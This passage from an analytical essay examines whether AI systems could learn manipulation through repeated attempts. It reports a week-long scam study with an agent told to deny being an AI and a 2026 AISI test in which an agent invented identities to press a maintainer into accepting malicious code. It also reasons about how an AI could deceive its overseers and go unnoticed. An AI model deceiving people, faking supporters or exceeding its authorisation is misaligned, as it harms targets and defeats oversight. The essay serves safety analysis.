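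| Recruiting helpers | A clear yes or no from each person, but their loyalty shows only later | Depends on how much they knew when they refused | Only if one of them reports it |
| Deceiving suspicious people who can check | Late and often misleading, because they may hide their suspicion | High, because they warn others | Usually |
| Acting against her interests for weeks | Small signs every day, the result only at the end | Weeks of work and her trust | Often, though she may explain away an early loss |

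A small daily risk also adds up. If Daniel has a 2% chance of being found out each day, he has an 87% chance of lasting a week but only a 3% chance of lasting six months. If the daily risk is 0.5%, the chances are 97% and 41%. Two deceivers who do about equally well in a week-long study could therefore differ enormously over six months. (This assumes a constant risk. In practice it might fall as she comes to trust him, or rise as he tells her more things that she could check.)

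All this favours the view that influence must be practised on people, and that such practice is hard to get. A system that learned by trial and error would need to complete many long deceptions, and its early failures would put people on guard.

Slow feedback can still be plentiful. A fraudster who spends three months on each victim, one at a time, can finish 40 attempts in ten years. A system that runs 1,000 conversations at once has 1,000 results after three months, and its developer can use all of them to train the next version. The system can also look up what it told each person, which a human liar has to remember. In The National's *AI agents are helping criminals to commit cyber crimes more cheaply* (2026), cybersecurity experts say that agents can already manage many scam conversations at once and keep a separate record for each target. They add that a person may still need to take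 over when a target becomes suspicious.

### A week of friendship with a model

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with human operators over seven days. The study was about romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment.

The 22 participants came mostly from a university community. Each texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day and believed that both were people. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training. The other was an agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was instructed to deny being an AI. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, but the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

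Participants trusted the model significantly more than the human partner and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. They described it as attentive and a good listener. When it asked them to install an app, 46% did, compared with 18% when a human partner asked.

The result for trust is stronger than the result for the app, where the percentages represent ten people against four. If the human partners and the model had been equally persuasive and had dealt with separate groups of 22, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The apps also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, which some people may have had more use for.

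The human partners were also beginners at this kind of manipulation. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of experience, and that many are desperate to succeed because they work under threat. So the experiment doesn't show that a model can beat a practised manipulator. But after a pilot with four people, the model kept up a false friendship for a week. The researchers had given it only instructions, a persona and a way to store its memories, and had not trained it on conversations of this kind.

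The model also made mistakes without being exposed. It forgot one participant's name and introduced itself to someone it already knew, and people accepted its excuse that it was being forgetful. Some participants briefly suspected that it was an AI, often because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. This suggests that a long deception can survive a single slip. However, the study required participants to keep talking for a week, whereas outside the study a stranger who noticed something odd could stop replying. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled also withdrew, for reasons that the researchers considered unrelated to the study.

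Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight. It might also mean that the conversations contained clues and that a warning on the first day would have helped participants notice them. Staff who audit an AI system have that warning from the start.

Installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. Scammers also begin with small requests, but psychologists have found that agreeing to a small request makes people only slightly more likely, on average, to agree to a larger one.

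### Attachment and dependence

People also form close relationships with chatbots that don't pretend to be human. Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Gressel and colleagues cite research showing that users can form deep, one-sided bonds with conversational AI, and a participant in their own study described her week with the model as "almost addictive".

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contests with expert persuaders, the effect of a single conversation on opinion had mostly faded five to ten months later. Attachment could make up for this, because a companion can repeat its advice every day. It can also put emotional pressure on someone who depends on it, as the fundraiser did when he let a lonely donor feel that his calls would stop if she stopped donating.

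A person can be fond of a chatbot and still ignore its advice. In Santoro and colleagues' experiment, good listening made people like the canvasser more without making her story more persuasive. Research on flattery has similarly found that it makes people like the flatterer more but is much less reliable at getting him what he wants. The evidence that people become attached to chatbots is stronger than the evidence on how often dependence on them leads people to act against their own interests.

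### What scammers leave to people

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. New workers needed no experience, because they had playbooks for running conversations and answering objections.

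The playbooks are evidence that records can replace some practice, because they let a beginner use the lessons of other people's attempts straight away. A language model can also follow them, in any language the scammers need. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said that workers used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None reported that a model was running a whole scam by itself, mainly, they said, because forced labour was still cheaper.

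In the last stage, once a victim trusts the worker, senior specialists take over and persuade the victim to invest large sums. Insiders said that this stage requires improvising and reading emotions closely, and that a mistake could waste weeks of work. So the organisations with the most experience of this kind of manipulation give their most practised people the stage where a mistake loses the most. We would expect this if such skill comes from practice, though managers may also want to keep control of the money.

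Scammers can also avoid the people hardest to deceive. They drop targets who rarely reply or keep expressing doubts, and concentrate on those who seem lonely and trusting. A system that needs one particular auditor's approval can't move on to someone else if she is sceptical, so high success rates among selected victims would be weak evidence that it could deceive her.

The early stages of a scam may be easy to practise unnoticed. Gressel and colleagues had a model write 250 week-long conversations like those in the first two stages, then ran them through safety filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's filter flagged the most, 18.8%, but all the filters' flags were false alarms, such as a friendly remark mistaken for harassment. The messages didn't raise genuine alarms because most of them were harmless when read individually.

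### Why 300 attempts may not be 300 chances

A system that can make many attempts doesn't need to be good at any one of them. The earlier example of 300 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, works out as follows:

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This assumes that the attempts are independent. But people who have heard about an earlier attempt check identities and compare messages, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. If somebody warns the others after the 20th attempt and nobody falls for the trick after that, only the first 20 attempts could have worked, and the system's probability of succeeding at least once is 18%, however many more messages it sends.

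Attempts can also share a weakness. Suppose a false story has a one in ten chance of being good enough to fool 10% of people, and otherwise fools nobody. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success on average, but 300 attempts with the same story have only about a 10% chance of producing any success. To do better, the system has to change the story, which requires working out why the first one failed.

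How quickly warnings spread depends on who the targets are. Three hundred strangers in different countries may never talk to each other, and people who realise they nearly fell for a scam may be too embarrassed to mention it. But twenty engineers who supervise the same AI system talk every day. The 95% figure is therefore more relevant to fraud against the public than to an AI system deceiving its overseers.

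### The software maintainer

In July 2026, some AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models (*Incident Report*, 2026). The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the test that nobody had authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

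In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Without having been told to deceive anyone, it invented identities and used them to press the maintainer who reviews proposed changes to accept its code.

The first person to object was an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he posted a warning, and the agent argued with him under one name and used another to support its argument. Because two people seemed to disagree with him, Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

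False supporters can be effective because people are reluctant to disagree with a group. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people went along with a unanimous group's obviously wrong answer about a third of the time. When one other person dissented, they went along only 5 to 10% of the time. The agent's second identity made it look as if other people agreed with the agent, but Demir gave the maintainer someone who disagreed.

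The agent's false identity worked better than its argument. Demir told Reuters that he took the agent for a person because he could tell it was lying (Carrier Management, 2026). An agent can apparently keep someone believing it is a person even when he catches it in a lie.

The failure is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. Even if nine in ten worked, the first one studied would have a 10% chance of being a failure. The lie was also unusually easy to check, because Demir could run the code. He couldn't have tested a lie about somebody's intentions that way. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

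The incident does show that a model may start a deception like this without being told to, at least under these conditions. AISI cautions that the conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. AISI couldn't determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic has said it plans to examine the transcripts.

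The case also shows that one attempt can hurt or help another. While investigating the proposed change, Demir found a second trap that the agent had set for the same developer, so the failure of one attempt helped to expose another. But later agents also found and reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online, so they could build on earlier attempts without any retraining.

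### Other attempts on people who could check

In another case earlier in 2026, an account belonging to an established contributor to the Fedora operating system proposed an incorrect fix to its installer. According to It's FOSS, the maintainer objected, but the account kept replying with AI-generated arguments until he gave in. The team later reversed the change, but two related ones had already gone out in a release. Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* reports that the account's owner denied involvement and said somebody had compromised his login details.

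The fix was wrong, but that doesn't mean anyone intended harm, and it isn't clear how closely a person was directing the AI. Still, the maintainer had the knowledge to judge the fix and had already rejected it once. A program that can keep replying indefinitely can wear such a person down without understanding him particularly well. The account's history may also have helped, since the maintainer would have had less reason to be patient with a newcomer.

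PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* describes a case that came to light in October 2026. During a test on randomly chosen web pages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder, which a spam filter caught. Anthropic says the model wrote the tip as sample content for a practice task and wasn't trying to mislead the police, so the case is less like manipulation than it looks.

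The delay in noticing the fabricated tip is more relevant here. The police received it on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). People are harder to deceive once they have been warned, but someone has to notice the deception first. At five attempts a day, an agent that really was trying to deceive people could have made 360 attempts in those 72 days.
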